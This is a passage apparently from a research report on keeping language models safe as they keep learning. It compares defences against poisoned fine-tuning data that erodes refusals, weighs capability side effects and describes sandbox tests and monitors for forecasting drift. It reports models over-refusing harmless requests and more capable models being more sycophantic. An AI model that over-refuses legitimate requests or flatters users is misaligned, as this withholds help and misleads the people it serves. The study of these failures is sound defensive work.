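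In a model with two weights, if g = (3, 4) and the protected direction is (1, 0), then Uᵀg = 3, U Uᵀg = (3, 0), and g′ = (0, 4). The first weight does not change, and the length of the update falls from √(3² + 4²) = 5 to 4. For a small step, the new-task error falls by about 16η instead of about 25η, so the model loses more than a third of its immediate progress. If the new task depended only on the first weight, with g = (3, 0), the update would be zero and the model could not learn the task this way.

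A method called A-GEM (Average Gradient Episodic Memory) is less strict. It computes the gradient g_safe of the safety error on stored examples and intervenes only if the product g · g_safe is negative, which means that the step would increase the safety error. It then uses

g′ = g − (g · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe

If g_safe = (1, 0), A-GEM leaves the update (3, 4) alone, because that step also lowers the safety error. It would change (−3, 4) to (0, 4). Both rules guarantee protection only for very small steps, because a direction that doesn't change the safety error at the current weights may raise it a little further along.

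Projection would interfere little with learning new tasks if safety depended on only a few directions. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives some evidence for this, reporting that safety gradients lie in a small number of directions while new-task gradients spread over many. But the two kinds of gradient often conflict, and the safety directions have to be estimated accurately at each step. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) describes a related design that keeps the parts of the weights most relevant to safety fixed and restricts other changes to directions that barely affect how the model processes harmful inputs.

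### Merging models after training

Model merging repairs the damage to safety behaviour after the model has been trained on a new task. A method called MagMax compares the model with θ₀, the base model's weights before safety training. It measures how much each weight had changed from θ₀ by the end of safety training and by the end of training on the new task. For each weight, it multiplies the larger change by a scaling factor and adds the result to θ₀.

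For each weight, MagMax keeps the largest change from the base model in either direction, whether or not that change was important for refusals. Suppose safety training raised a weight by 0.03 and later training brought it back to 0.01 above the base. MagMax keeps the 0.03, which restores the effect of safety training on that weight. If later training had instead pushed the weight to 0.05 below the base, MagMax would keep that change and discard the one from safety training.

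### How the methods performed on customers' data

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) compared all these methods in a fine-tuning service, where a company controls how a model is trained on data supplied by a customer. The researchers first gave Llama 2 7B safety training on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that looked harmful. They then trained copies of the model on school maths problems, judging whether film reviews were positive, or writing Python code. The methods that use stored safety examples had 250 of them for maths and reviews and 500 for code.

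The table shows the results when the customer's data was harmless. Each cell gives the attack success rate, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, followed by accuracy on the task, both in per cent.

| Method | Maths | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |
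| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |

After ordinary training on harmless maths problems, a model complied with two thirds of harmful requests. DER almost eliminated this compliance with only a modest loss in maths performance, as the model solved 110 of 500 problems instead of 124. The model trained with A-GEM was nearly as safe and slightly better at the tasks. With EWC, most of the safety loss from maths training remained, and coding accuracy fell by more than half. EWC holds individual weights in place, which was much less effective here than checking the model's answers to stored harmful requests, as DER and A-GEM do.

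The researchers then replaced a tenth of the customer's data with harmful requests and compliant answers. They kept the three methods with the best balance and added three existing defences. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the training data, Lisa alternates between safety data and the customer's data while limiting how far the weights move, and SafeLoRA projects the finished weight changes onto directions associated with safety.

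| Method | Maths | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.7 / 22.4 | 78.3 / 94.5 | 86.9 / 20.1 |
| DER | 2.3 / 20.8 | 5.9 / 94.3 | 1.7 / 19.5 |
| A-GEM | 16.6 / 20.6 | 15.0 / 94.6 | 6.8 / 17.7 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.3 |
| SafeInstr | 5.8 / 21.4 | 6.4 / 94.7 | 7.2 / 19.5 |
| Lisa | 1.8 / 20.0 | 6.6 / 95.1 | 1.2 / 17.1 |
| SafeLoRA | 24.4 / 23.0 | 72.4 / 94.7 | 35.5 / 18.3 |

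A-GEM did much worse on this data, in which the customer's examples directly contradict the safety training, but DER remained effective. Alssum and colleagues conclude that DER outperforms the existing defences, but Lisa had a lower attack success rate on maths and code, so their conclusion depends on DER's better task accuracy. The LwF figures should be treated with caution because its three attack success rates are the same with harmless data as with poisoned data, which would be very unlikely in separate training runs. When harmful examples made up a fifth of the maths data, LwF's attack success rate rose to 55.6 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent for DER.

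Models trained with DER also refused more harmless requests, which the attack success rate does not measure. When harmless requests looked harmful, models trained with DER after poisoning refused between 9 and 16 per cent of them, against about 1 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison leaves out the safety-trained model before fine-tuning, so DER may have added these refusals or only preserved them. A company would want to know which, because customers may abandon an assistant that refuses ordinary questions.

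When the maths experiment was repeated on two other model families, DER reduced the attack success rate from 83.7 to 7.1 per cent in Mistral-7B and from 78.8 to 4.0 per cent in Gemma-2B. Accuracy was slightly lower in Mistral and slightly higher in Gemma. In every experiment, the model learned only one new task after its safety training. The results are therefore good evidence about one-off fine-tuning, but they do not show whether the protection would last through the many updates of a continually learning system.

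### Leaving out the examples that do the damage

Replay requires a company to keep suitable safety examples. The company could instead leave harmful examples out of the new training data, but filters for toxic text can't catch all the examples that weaken refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that training on as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety, and proposes scoring each example for the risk it poses.

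Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, estimate this risk from the size of the correction that each example would cause. For every batch of examples, their program first measures the model's error on each one and drops those more than one standard deviation from the average, which is about a third. For each remaining example i, with input xᵢ and target answer yᵢ, it computes

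Gᵢ = ‖∇L(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)‖

which is the length of the gradient from that example alone. It finds the median of these lengths, keeps the examples closest to the median, up to a fifth of the batch, and trains only on those. This excludes the examples that would change the model most, along with those that would teach it very little.

In a first test, the researchers trained models on 3,000 examples chosen from 15,000 harmless instructions. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 2.1 per cent of harmful requests before training. Afterwards it complied with 18.4 per cent when the examples were those with the largest gradients, 12.7 per cent when they were chosen at random, and 5.8 per cent when they were near the median. The three selection methods ranked in the same order for Llama-3.1-8B.

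The examples with the largest gradients tended to have very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens compared with 54.6 for those near the median. A model that normally answers in full sentences needs a large correction to produce a single word. Bach and colleagues suggest that such corrections pull the model back towards its behaviour before safety training. Models trained on these examples did end up closer to their pre-trained versions, but the gradients were only weakly aligned with that direction. The suggestion also fits poorly with one result from Alssum and colleagues, whose film-review task has the shortest answers but did the least damage when the data was harmless.

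The main experiment is closer to continual learning. Three models learned four tasks in sequence: general instructions, school maths, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. The table again gives the attack success rate and then task accuracy in per cent, averaged over the stages of training and three repetitions.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 / 59.1 | 44.2 / 46.5 | 16.6 / 54.2 |
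| Random selection | 31.1 / 58.9 | 31.9 / 46.8 | 11.8 / 55.0 |
| Penalty on KL divergence | 33.5 / 61.0 | 43.6 / 46.4 | 17.8 / 54.8 |
| EWC | 17.4 / 59.5 | 40.2 / 46.2 | 14.1 / 55.0 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 / 55.7 | 23.3 / 47.9 | 6.8 / 58.8 |
| Selection near the median | 10.2 / 60.9 | 18.3 / 46.4 | 6.0 / 58.1 |

O-LoRA is related to projection because it puts each task's changes in directions perpendicular to those of earlier tasks. It nearly matched the selection method on Qwen3. Some of the benefit of selection came from training on less data, since random selection alone reduced the attack success rate. In Qwen2.5, choosing which examples to use lowered the rate further, from 31.1 to 10.2 per cent.

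Penalising KL divergence from the safety-trained version hardly helped, perhaps because the researchers measured the divergence only on ordinary training examples. On Llama, EWC slightly lowered the attack success rate on the test in the table, but on HarmBench, a more varied set of attacks, the rate was 31.0 per cent with EWC and 27.8 without. Selection near the median reduced the HarmBench rate to 5.0 per cent.

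Selection increases the computation required by 51 per cent, and it didn't preserve the original level of safety. Averaged over the four tasks, the attack success rate was still about five times its starting value in Qwen2.5 and nearly six times in Llama. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients gave lower rates, at 8.4 and 13.3 per cent, but it reduced task accuracy by one or two points, and both models still complied with harmful requests several times as often as they did at the start.

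### Protecting abilities during safety training

Safety training can also cause forgetting, making a model worse at following instructions or recalling facts. Developers call this loss the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a form of gradient projection that reduces it, called OGPSA (Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment). The formula is still g′ = g − U Uᵀ g, but g is now the gradient of the safety error and U holds the directions that matter for general abilities.

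The method finds those directions using two sets of examples, one about helpfulness and one about truthfulness, with at most 200 examples in each. It computes a gradient for each set, scales the first to length 1, and subtracts from the second any overlap with the first, so that the two are perpendicular. It repeats the calculation every few steps because the important directions change as the weights change.

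The main results come from two models that went through two rounds of safety training. In Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary safety training lowered the score for following instructions from 64.3 to 51.9 per cent, while OGPSA kept it at 64.0. The score on StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, rose from 44.8 to 95.5 with ordinary training and to 97.1 with OGPSA. In Llama-3.1-8B, OGPSA preserved more of the ability to follow instructions than ordinary training did, but safety scores were lower. The score for following instructions was originally 67.3, and fell to 43.3 with ordinary training and 57.7 with OGPSA. StrongReject was 99.9 with ordinary training and 94.5 with OGPSA, and another safety score was 59.4 and 45.8 respectively.

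The method protected only the abilities that the examples represented. When Sun and colleagues protected only helpfulness during one round of training, Qwen's accuracy on short factual questions was 1.9 per cent, compared with 3.2 per cent when they protected only truthfulness. When they calculated both directions once and never updated them, accuracy was 1.5 per cent, no better than without protection. If someone used projection to protect refusals, directions estimated from refusals to write malware might likewise not protect refusals to help with fraud, and the estimates would go out of date as the system learned.

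If a continually learning system's refusals weaken, OGPSA could let the developer repeat part of the safety training without erasing what the system has learned since release. Sun and colleagues did not test this use. Their method also preserves skills, which matters when judging whether such safety work speeds up capabilities.

### Controllers that must respect limits

A robot's safety behaviour consists of staying within physical limits while its surroundings or its own body change. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, define the problem with two conditions. If π is the controller's current way of choosing actions, then for every set of conditions k that it has met so far,

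R_k(π) ≥ R\*_k − ε and C_k(π) ≤ d_k

Here R_k(π) is its expected reward under those conditions, R\*_k is the reward it achieved when it learned them, and ε is the amount of forgetting allowed. C_k(π) is the expected cost of breaking the safety rule, and d_k is the highest cost the designer accepts. The cost limit also applies to the conditions it is learning now.

The study compared eight learning methods in three simulations. In two of them, running robots had to obey a speed limit while losing legs and regaining them every million steps. In the third, a robot arm closed taps and drawers and pushed buttons without tipping over a coffee mug. Ordinary EWC preserved the robots' ability to earn rewards but did little for safety, since a method that protects earlier learning also preserves unsafe habits. For one running robot, the average speed-violation score was 7,368 without EWC and 6,423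 with it. For the other, the score rose from 9,181 to 11,062 with EWC.

The researchers therefore subtracted five times the safety cost from the reward and kept the EWC penalty, a combination they call Safe EWC. The first robot's safety cost fell to 393, and its final reward was about a fifth lower than with ordinary EWC. The robot arm completed only 14 per cent of its tasks, against 88 per cent with ordinary EWC, so much of its safety came from failing to do the job. The researchers also tried giving less protection to weights associated with unsafe behaviour, so that later learning could overwrite them, but this did not reliably reduce violations.

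Safety violations rose when the task changed. With CPO (constrained policy optimisation), a standard method for learning under safety limits, the arm tipped the mug much more often just after it switched from the tap to the button, even though the rule about the mug had not changed. Violations rose again when the arm later returned to the button task, as if it had to relearn the rule. An average over the whole sequence would hide these spikes, so a developer should also measure safety immediately after each change.

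These simulations were easier than many real deployments in one respect, because the researchers told the learning methods when conditions changed. The researchers also required safety limits to be met only on average. A rocket engine controller may not be allowed a single violation, and Coursey and colleagues leave that problem open.

### Longer sequences, larger models and other kinds of safety

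These experiments on language models used models with at most about eight billion weights, and the longest sequence had four tasks. *SafeAnchor* (2026) proposes a method for addressing losses of safety behaviour that accumulate as a model adapts to one domain after another, but a product updated daily would go through hundreds of rounds in its first year.

Safe behaviour after a few updates may be a poor guide to behaviour after later ones. Peng and colleagues, whose work Bach and colleagues draw on, changed the weights of several open models by random amounts. Refusals barely changed until the weights were a certain distance from their original values, then collapsed abruptly, whereas skills declined gradually. A system could therefore pass its refusal tests after many small updates and fail after the next, so its developer needs a rule for accepting or rejecting each update.

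Evidence is mixed on whether larger models forget more. Lampinen thinks they forget less, but Bach and colleagues cite two studies that suggest the opposite. Luo and colleagues found that forgetting grew with model size, and Ji and colleagues found that larger models returned faster at first to the behaviour they had before safety training. The result from Ji and colleagues is the most relevant here because they studied the kind of training that produces refusals, but it doesn't show how a frontier model would behave with DER or projection in place.

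The tests also cover a narrow part of safety. Alssum and colleagues and Bach and colleagues both used Llama Guard 3, an automated judge, to decide whether answers to harmful requests were unsafe. Bach and colleagues also tested truthfulness, and selecting examples near the median gave better scores than ordinary fine-tuning in all three models. But neither study tested whether a model would deceive or flatter its users.

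Different safety behaviours can erode at different rates. When Ung and colleagues taught a model to recognise toxic statements and then trained it on common-sense questions, its accuracy on the first task fell by 38 percentage points overall and 48 points for statements about Muslims. A company that checked only refusals would miss this loss, and one that checked only overall accuracy would underestimate it for the group most affected.

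## Judging whether a safety method also speeds up capabilities

A model can forget its skills as well as its refusals, so a method that protects its refusals may also help companies build systems that become steadily more capable with use. This would be a capability externality, an advance in general AI ability that results from work meant to improve safety. Many safety methods carry little of this risk. For example, a filter that blocks harmful requests does not make the model behind it better at mathematics.

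### The same memory can hold refusals or skills

The problem is easiest to see in replay, because the training program works the same way whatever the stored examples contain. Storing refusals keeps the model refusing, while storing maths solutions and computer programs lets it keep those skills as it learns others.

Model developers already use replay for skills. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built on Nemotron 3 Super, an open model from Nvidia. Its developers mixed in some of Nemotron's original training data and new examples that Nemotron generated. They note one advantage of generated examples: a developer can aim them at particular abilities, such as chat, following instructions and reasoning.

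Developers can also use these methods for safety. Outsiders can rarely obtain the data a company used for safety training, so Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, have the model generate substitute safety examples. They report that mixing these into later training greatly reduces the loss of safety, with similar performance on the new task. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for skills, though only in a toy model with two million weights. The model learned four operations on three-digit inputs one after another, including addition and sorting, and adding examples it had generated eliminated forgetting.

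Replay also preserves knowledge in larger models. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) covers models with 99 million to six billion weights, which learned from general web text, then French, then German. In the largest model, the average prediction error across the three kinds of text was 1.47 without replay, 1.08 with 25 per cent replay and 0.97 with 50 per cent. Replay reduced the error at every model size.

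These are large amounts of replay, but preserving refusals seems to need very little. When Alssum and colleagues trained a model on maths data containing some harmful examples, a memory of 250 safety examples held the attack success rate to 2.3 per cent, and a memory of 50 held it to 3.5 per cent. The two settings are too different to compare exactly, but they suggest that a company could publish a small memory that protects refusals without showing others how to make a model accumulate skills.

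Gradient projection is less reassuring, because it can protect skills with few examples. In one round of safety training, Sun and colleagues used 100 examples of helpfulness and 100 of truthfulness to choose the protected directions. The model followed instructions as well as before and answered short factual questions slightly better, and its StrongReject score for resisting harmful requests rose from 44.8 to 71.3. When they instead replayed 10,000 general examples during the safety training, the model kept its factual accuracy, but its StrongReject score rose only to 46.9.

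A memory of safety examples may also preserve some skills without any swap. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado filled a memory with 350 harmful requests and suitable refusals, plus 150 harmless requests that looked harmful and helpful answers to them. They then measured how much of each earlier skill the model lost while learning three tasks:

F = (1/(T − 1)) Σⱼ (maxₖ aₖ,ⱼ − a_T,ⱼ)

Here T is the number of tasks, aₖ,ⱼ is the score on task j after training stage k, and the sum covers every task except the last. F is the average drop from a task's best score to its final one. It was at most 2.3 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.2 with replay. The spillover was small, and part of it may have come from the set-up, since the replay runs took 1,032 training steps per task instead of 936 and grouped the examples differently.

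The same experiments show that the safety value of retaining a model's behaviour depends on how safe the model was originally. The version of Mistral tested complied with 52.1 per cent of harmful requests at the start. After three tasks with DER, which trains the model to match its original scores, it still complied with 46.7 per cent. When replay trained it on written refusals, the rate was 1.0 per cent, but the model also refused 66.4 per cent of harmless requests that looked harmful, up from 13.0 per cent.

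### How safety projects can speed up continual learning

Safety researchers warned in 2026 that their own projects on continual learning could also make AI systems better at it. Conceptual work on possible designs helps people decide which risks to take seriously, but it can also show other researchers which designs are promising. Researchers building a safer design often have to improve its performance too, because companies are unlikely to adopt one that works badly. An evaluation of how well an agent learns on the job would reveal dangerous abilities, but it would also give developers a score to improve.

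They did not conclude that safety researchers should avoid such projects. A capability advance that many companies adopt affects AI development, and therefore its safety, more than most safety work does. Helping a safer design succeed could be very valuable, though it is often unclear whether the overall effect is good or bad. They asked anyone who tries this to have a clear reason to expect no overall acceleration, or a reason why the acceleration is worth accepting.

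A safety method can also bring a dangerous system into use sooner without improving any of its skills. A company might hold back a model that updates its own weights because customers would not tolerate its failures. Suppose the model has a 20 per cent chance of being released and, if released, a 10 per cent chance of causing a serious accident, so the overall chance of an accident is 2 per cent. If a new safety method halves the risk after release, but the company's added confidence raises the chance of release to 60 per cent, the overall chance rises to 3 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the method would reduce the overall risk if the chance of release stayed below 40 per cent. The danger is greatest when a company overestimates how safe the method has made its system, or when other people would suffer most of the harm from an accident.

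### Two disputed precedents

The best-known precedent is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the second model rates highly. The method made language models safe and manageable enough for companies to offer them to the public, but it probably also sped up progress towards dangerous abilities.

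Paul Christiano worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 and defended that work in 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that the simplest plausible strategies for making AI act as people intend involve human participation, and he was not persuaded that the research had done more harm than good. But he did not think progress in RLHF was automatically progress in safety. He also thought the method mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well.

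A commenter found this hard to believe so soon after the success of ChatGPT. The commenter credited most of that success to RLHF, which they saw as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. They guessed that ChatGPT had helped capabilities research as much as an extra investment of about $10 billion, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. But ChatGPT was also free and easy to use, so it is hard to say how much of the public's interest came from the training method.

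Much of the dispute is about what would have happened without the safety research. One comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argues that others would have developed RLHF anyway. According to the comment, John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, already specialised in reinforcement learning and would have tried RLHF or something equally good. If so, the earlier research brought ChatGPT forward only by the time his team would have needed to catch up.

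Another suggestion in the debate, offered tentatively, was to leave RLHF to companies that needed it for their products. Safety researchers could then study the problems it would not solve, such as models that learn to win approval instead of doing what people want. The same division of labour is possible in continual learning. Companies have strong reasons to help models retain skills, but much less reason to test whether a model still refuses harmful requests after hundreds of updates.

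OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, is a different kind of precedent because it was primarily a capability advance. It probably accelerated capabilities, but it also helped make readable chain of thought the usual approach, which many safety researchers prefer to a method whose reasoning nobody can read. This precedent can justify deliberate acceleration only if companies would otherwise have adopted something worse, and nobody knows whether they would have.

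No study appears to have measured how much RLHF, o1 or any method for safer continual learning changed the pace of AI progress. Such a study would have to estimate when developers would have reached the same capabilities without it. Published experiments instead measure skills and refusals in particular models, which is much easier.

### Avoiding, steering or accepting the side effects

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika advise safety researchers to avoid capability externalities. They want research to make AI systems safer than ordinary capability growth would. This advice is sensible when a researcher can choose between several useful projects, since companies will pay for general ability anyway. But if researchers applied it strictly to continual learning, they would have to give up most methods that prevent forgetting, including replay, which protects refusals well.

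Supporters of differential development, which means trying to advance safer technologies ahead of more dangerous ones, would accept some acceleration of capabilities. They might improve text memory so that companies have less reason to update weights, especially since the first form of memory companies adopt may be hard to replace. This works only if companies use the better text memory instead of weight updates, because a company that used both would have a more capable system with the same unreadable changes in its weights.

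Some people think it matters little if a safety method also speeds up capabilities, because developers would find the method anyway. This argument is convincing for replay, which safety researchers borrowed from earlier work on retaining skills. It is weaker for a new method that nobody else is pursuing. The argument also applies to the safety benefit. If other people would soon have published a method that protects refusals, publishing it first brings the safety gain forward by only a short time.

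### Whether a safety test measures general ability

A developer needs to know whether the safety test measures anything besides general ability before asking how a method affects capabilities. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines this for many common tests. Its title refers to presenting gains in general ability as progress in safety.

They began with 26 chat models and the models' scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the scores in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Each model's capabilities score is then

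cᵢ = (B v)ᵢ

where v contains one multiplier for each test. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, chooses the multipliers that make the combined scores vary as much as possible between models. This single score accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation in the table.

The researchers then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety test, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings. If there are no ties, this is

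ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. Suppose that four models rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 for ability and 1, 3, 2 and 4 for safety. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, or 80 per cent. Ren and colleagues arranged all the safety scores so that higher means safer.

| Safety test | What a higher score indicates | Correlation with general ability |
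|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Better understanding of long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Better recognition of moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Better-rated conversations | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Smaller differences between groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | More resistance to attempts to bypass refusals | −31.4% |
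| Sycophancy | Less repetition of the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Less knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the correlation between capabilities tests averaged 67.5 per cent, and the researchers treated anything below 40 per cent as low. About half of the safety tests correlated closely with general ability. A developer could improve the first four scores in the table by training a larger model, without doing any safety work. More capable models were more sycophantic and had more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

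Scores on jailbreak tests have low correlations with capabilities, which is reassuring about research on forgetting because most of that research measures refusals. But the tests differ somewhat, since Ruellan and Benavides-Prado gave their models plain harmful requests, while Ren and colleagues used attempts to trick models into complying. The correlations also come from models available in 2024, and Ren and colleagues recommend measuring them again as training methods change.

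Later figures from Sun and colleagues give a limited check. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion weights before and after safety training. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose with size from 37.1 to 65.4 and then 73.5 per cent. StrongReject scores also rose with size, from 38.4 to 43.1 and then 44.8, so the rank correlation between the two scores is 100 per cent. But the StrongReject increase was only about six points, while ordinary safety training raised the score by 17 to 48 points, depending on the model and the training method, without changing a model's size. The size of the improvement therefore matters as well as the ranking. Three models from one family are also far too few to establish a general pattern.

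Ren and colleagues also conclude that theoretical arguments about alignment are a counterproductive guide for machine-learning research. This goes further than their evidence. A truthfulness test that mostly measures knowledge is a poor test, but that doesn't show that truthfulness is unimportant or that greater ability alone will make models truthful.

A low correlation between a safety test and general ability also doesn't show that a particular safety method has no effect on capabilities. Replay can greatly improve results on a refusal test that has little to do with general ability, but the same program can preserve programming skill if the developer replays programming examples instead. The correlation helps a developer choose a suitable test, but the method needs a separate assessment.

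### A procedure for judging a method

Judging whether a safety method also speeds up capabilities can begin with the obstacle the method removes. If that obstacle is forgetting, a developer can fill the memory with skills instead of refusals, or protect the directions that matter for skills, and then measure forgetting over a long sequence of tasks. The result should be compared with that of the best existing method for retaining skills. A method that only matches ordinary replay offers capabilities researchers nothing new, even if it is much better than training with no protection. The developers' reputation is a poor guide, since Ren and colleagues observe that research often counts as safety work simply because a safety team released it.

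Next, the developer should measure how much safety the method adds at equal ability, by training versions from the same starting model on the same new data for the same number of steps, then comparing those with similar skill scores. Without that control, a method can look safe because it has made the model useless. Sun and colleagues put one Qwen model through two rounds of safety training with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. The resulting model scored 100 on StrongReject, but it answered none of the short factual questions correctly, and its score for following instructions fell from 64.3 to 29.4. The developer should also count how many harmless requests the model refuses, because ordinary skill tests can miss these refusals.

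The effect on AI as a whole depends on who would adopt the method and why. A hospital that uses it to preserve refusals in a small model will have little effect on frontier AI. A leading AI company might use it internally to let agents improve over months of research, while offering the public a frozen system. If the company wants the method mainly to improve skills, it could drop the safety examples from the memory. The developer should also consider whether the method would make companies willing to release systems they would otherwise hold back.

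The developer then has to estimate how soon the method would appear anyway. If another group would publish it in six months, publishing now brings it forward by at most six months. Useful evidence includes similar papers, existing use in products and the number of groups with the necessary equipment. Self-generated replay, for example, appeared in *GR-SAP* in March 2026, the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* in April and *Forgetting in Language Models* in May, so withholding the idea would have delayed other researchers very little. Estimates for a new idea are much less reliable, particularly when companies keep their research secret.

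How much a safety method improves capabilities determines what its developer should publish. If the method keeps a system refusing harmful requests as it learns but adds little to skill retention, the developer can release everything. If it would greatly help systems accumulate skills, the developer could publish the safety results and withhold the settings that worked best for skills, or share the full method with a few outside researchers who can check it. Withholding details makes it harder for other people to find errors or use the method to make their own systems safer, and it achieves less when the method will soon appear elsewhere.

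### Two methods with the same safety gain

Methods A and B, and all the figures in this example, are invented for illustration. A research team tests both methods on the same model as it learns ten tasks, and compares them with the best existing method.

| Result after ten tasks | Existing method | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 12% | 4% | 4% |
| Harmless requests refused | 5% | 5% | 5% |
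| Average skill loss, memory of refusals | 8 points | 8 points | 7 points |
| Average skill loss, memory of skills | 6 points | 6 points | 1 point |

A and B protect refusals equally well, and neither makes the model refuse more harmless requests. With refusals in memory, they also affect skills almost equally, so a team that measured only the intended use might treat them as equivalent. When the team fills the memory with skills instead, A performs no better than the existing method, but B removes five of the six points of remaining loss.

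The team can publish method A in full. The method would give companies that already update their models' weights a better way to preserve refusals, but little new reason to update the weights more often.

B would interest any company that wants its agents to keep learning, whether or not it cares about refusals. A company that now relies on readable notes could also adopt B and move its agents' learning into the weights, where people cannot inspect it. Publication might bring this change forward by a few months if two other groups are close to finding B. If nobody else would find it for two years, publication could bring the change forward by up to two years, before anyone has reliable ways to test such systems.

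There is still a case for publishing B, since companies might adopt it for its skill retention and use the refusal memory as well. They might ignore A because it gives them no commercial advantage. The team would need evidence for this, such as a commitment from companies to keep safety examples in the memory and report the results. Without that evidence, publishing B protects refusals no better than publishing A, so the team should publish A and hold B back while it finds out how close other groups are.

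## Testing before release how a system may change

Whichever learning method a developer chooses, the system will keep changing after evaluators test it for release. Ideally they would test it again after every change, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible for a general-purpose system that changes often and differently for each customer. They propose that evaluators let copies of the system learn before release and observe how the copies' behaviour changes.

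These tests have two goals. The first is to find out what behaviour the system can develop, including how often ordinary use makes it unsafe or less competent, how easily an attacker can corrupt a well-behaved copy, and how far its abilities can grow. The second is to forecast how a particular copy will change. The first goal matters more for ordinary use because it shows how often things go wrong unintentionally. Forecasting matters more against attackers, since it can reveal that someone is steering a copy while there is still time to intervene.

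### Giving a system months of simulated experience

*AI Sandboxes* (2026) defines a sandbox as a controlled environment for testing an AI system at limited risk, with ways to isolate it, monitor it, intervene and record evidence. Suppose evaluators want to know whether a customer-service agent will learn to give refunds too freely. They can generate the experiences it learns from in three ways. They can write the whole sequence in advance, for example 500 complaints in a fixed order, so that they can compare two designs on identical input or include a planned attack. They can have language models play customers who react to the agent's replies, so that a customer who gets an undeserved refund may come back for another. If the product will be free to choose its own tasks, they can also let the agent decide what to do next.

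After each interaction the agent gets feedback, which can come from a fixed rule, a simulated customer's rating or the agent's own review of its work. It then learns through the same mechanisms it will use after release, so if the product combines notes with weight updates, the sandbox has to include both.

At regular intervals, the evaluators pause the agent's learning and run a fixed set of tests to estimate its behavioural profile at that moment. They then switch learning back on. Without the pause, the agent would learn from the tests, and each measurement would affect the next.

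Evaluators have to test more than the behaviour they expect to change. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a model that mentioned goblins more often after its developer rewarded a "Nerdy" personality. A behavioural profile also doesn't show which particular facts a system has stored. An agent that has stored a customer's billing record may be as honest and capable as before, but it can now leak the record, so evaluators need separate tests for leaks. To measure ability, they could adapt the approach in *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), which separates what a system could already do from what it gains through experience.

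One test run is not enough, because identical copies of a system can change differently by chance. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, repeatedly fed the output of the small model gpt-4o-mini back to it for 30 steps and grouped the final texts by similarity. In the main setting, two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different groups about 35 per cent of the time. An evaluator who found that an attack changed the outcome in half of all runs would have to compare that figure with the 35 per cent that differ without an attack.

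### Training a monitor to forecast behaviour

Every pause in a sandbox run also provides training data for a monitor, a program that forecasts how a copy will behave. If zₜ is the agent's state at session t, the monitor learns to estimate

P(bₜ₊ₕ is unacceptable | zₜ, xₜ₊₁, …, xₜ₊ₕ)

where xₜ₊₁ to xₜ₊ₕ are the next h sessions of input and bₜ₊ₕ is the behavioural profile after them. The sandbox supplies the right answers, because the evaluators measured the profile at session t + h. After release, the monitor could estimate the chance that a customer's copy will exceed a refund limit within twenty sessions. Long forecasts are harder because the agent's replies affect what customers ask next, so the monitor also has to anticipate the inputs.

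Evaluators should test the monitor on runs that were not in its training data. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a monitor that needs no access to a system's internals, recommends two measures. The first is the negative log-likelihood, which is −ln p if the monitor gave probability p to what happened. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent for an event that occurs scores 0.22, and a forecast of 20 per cent scores 1.61. The second is calibration, which means that about one in ten of the copies with a 10 per cent forecast of trouble should get into trouble.

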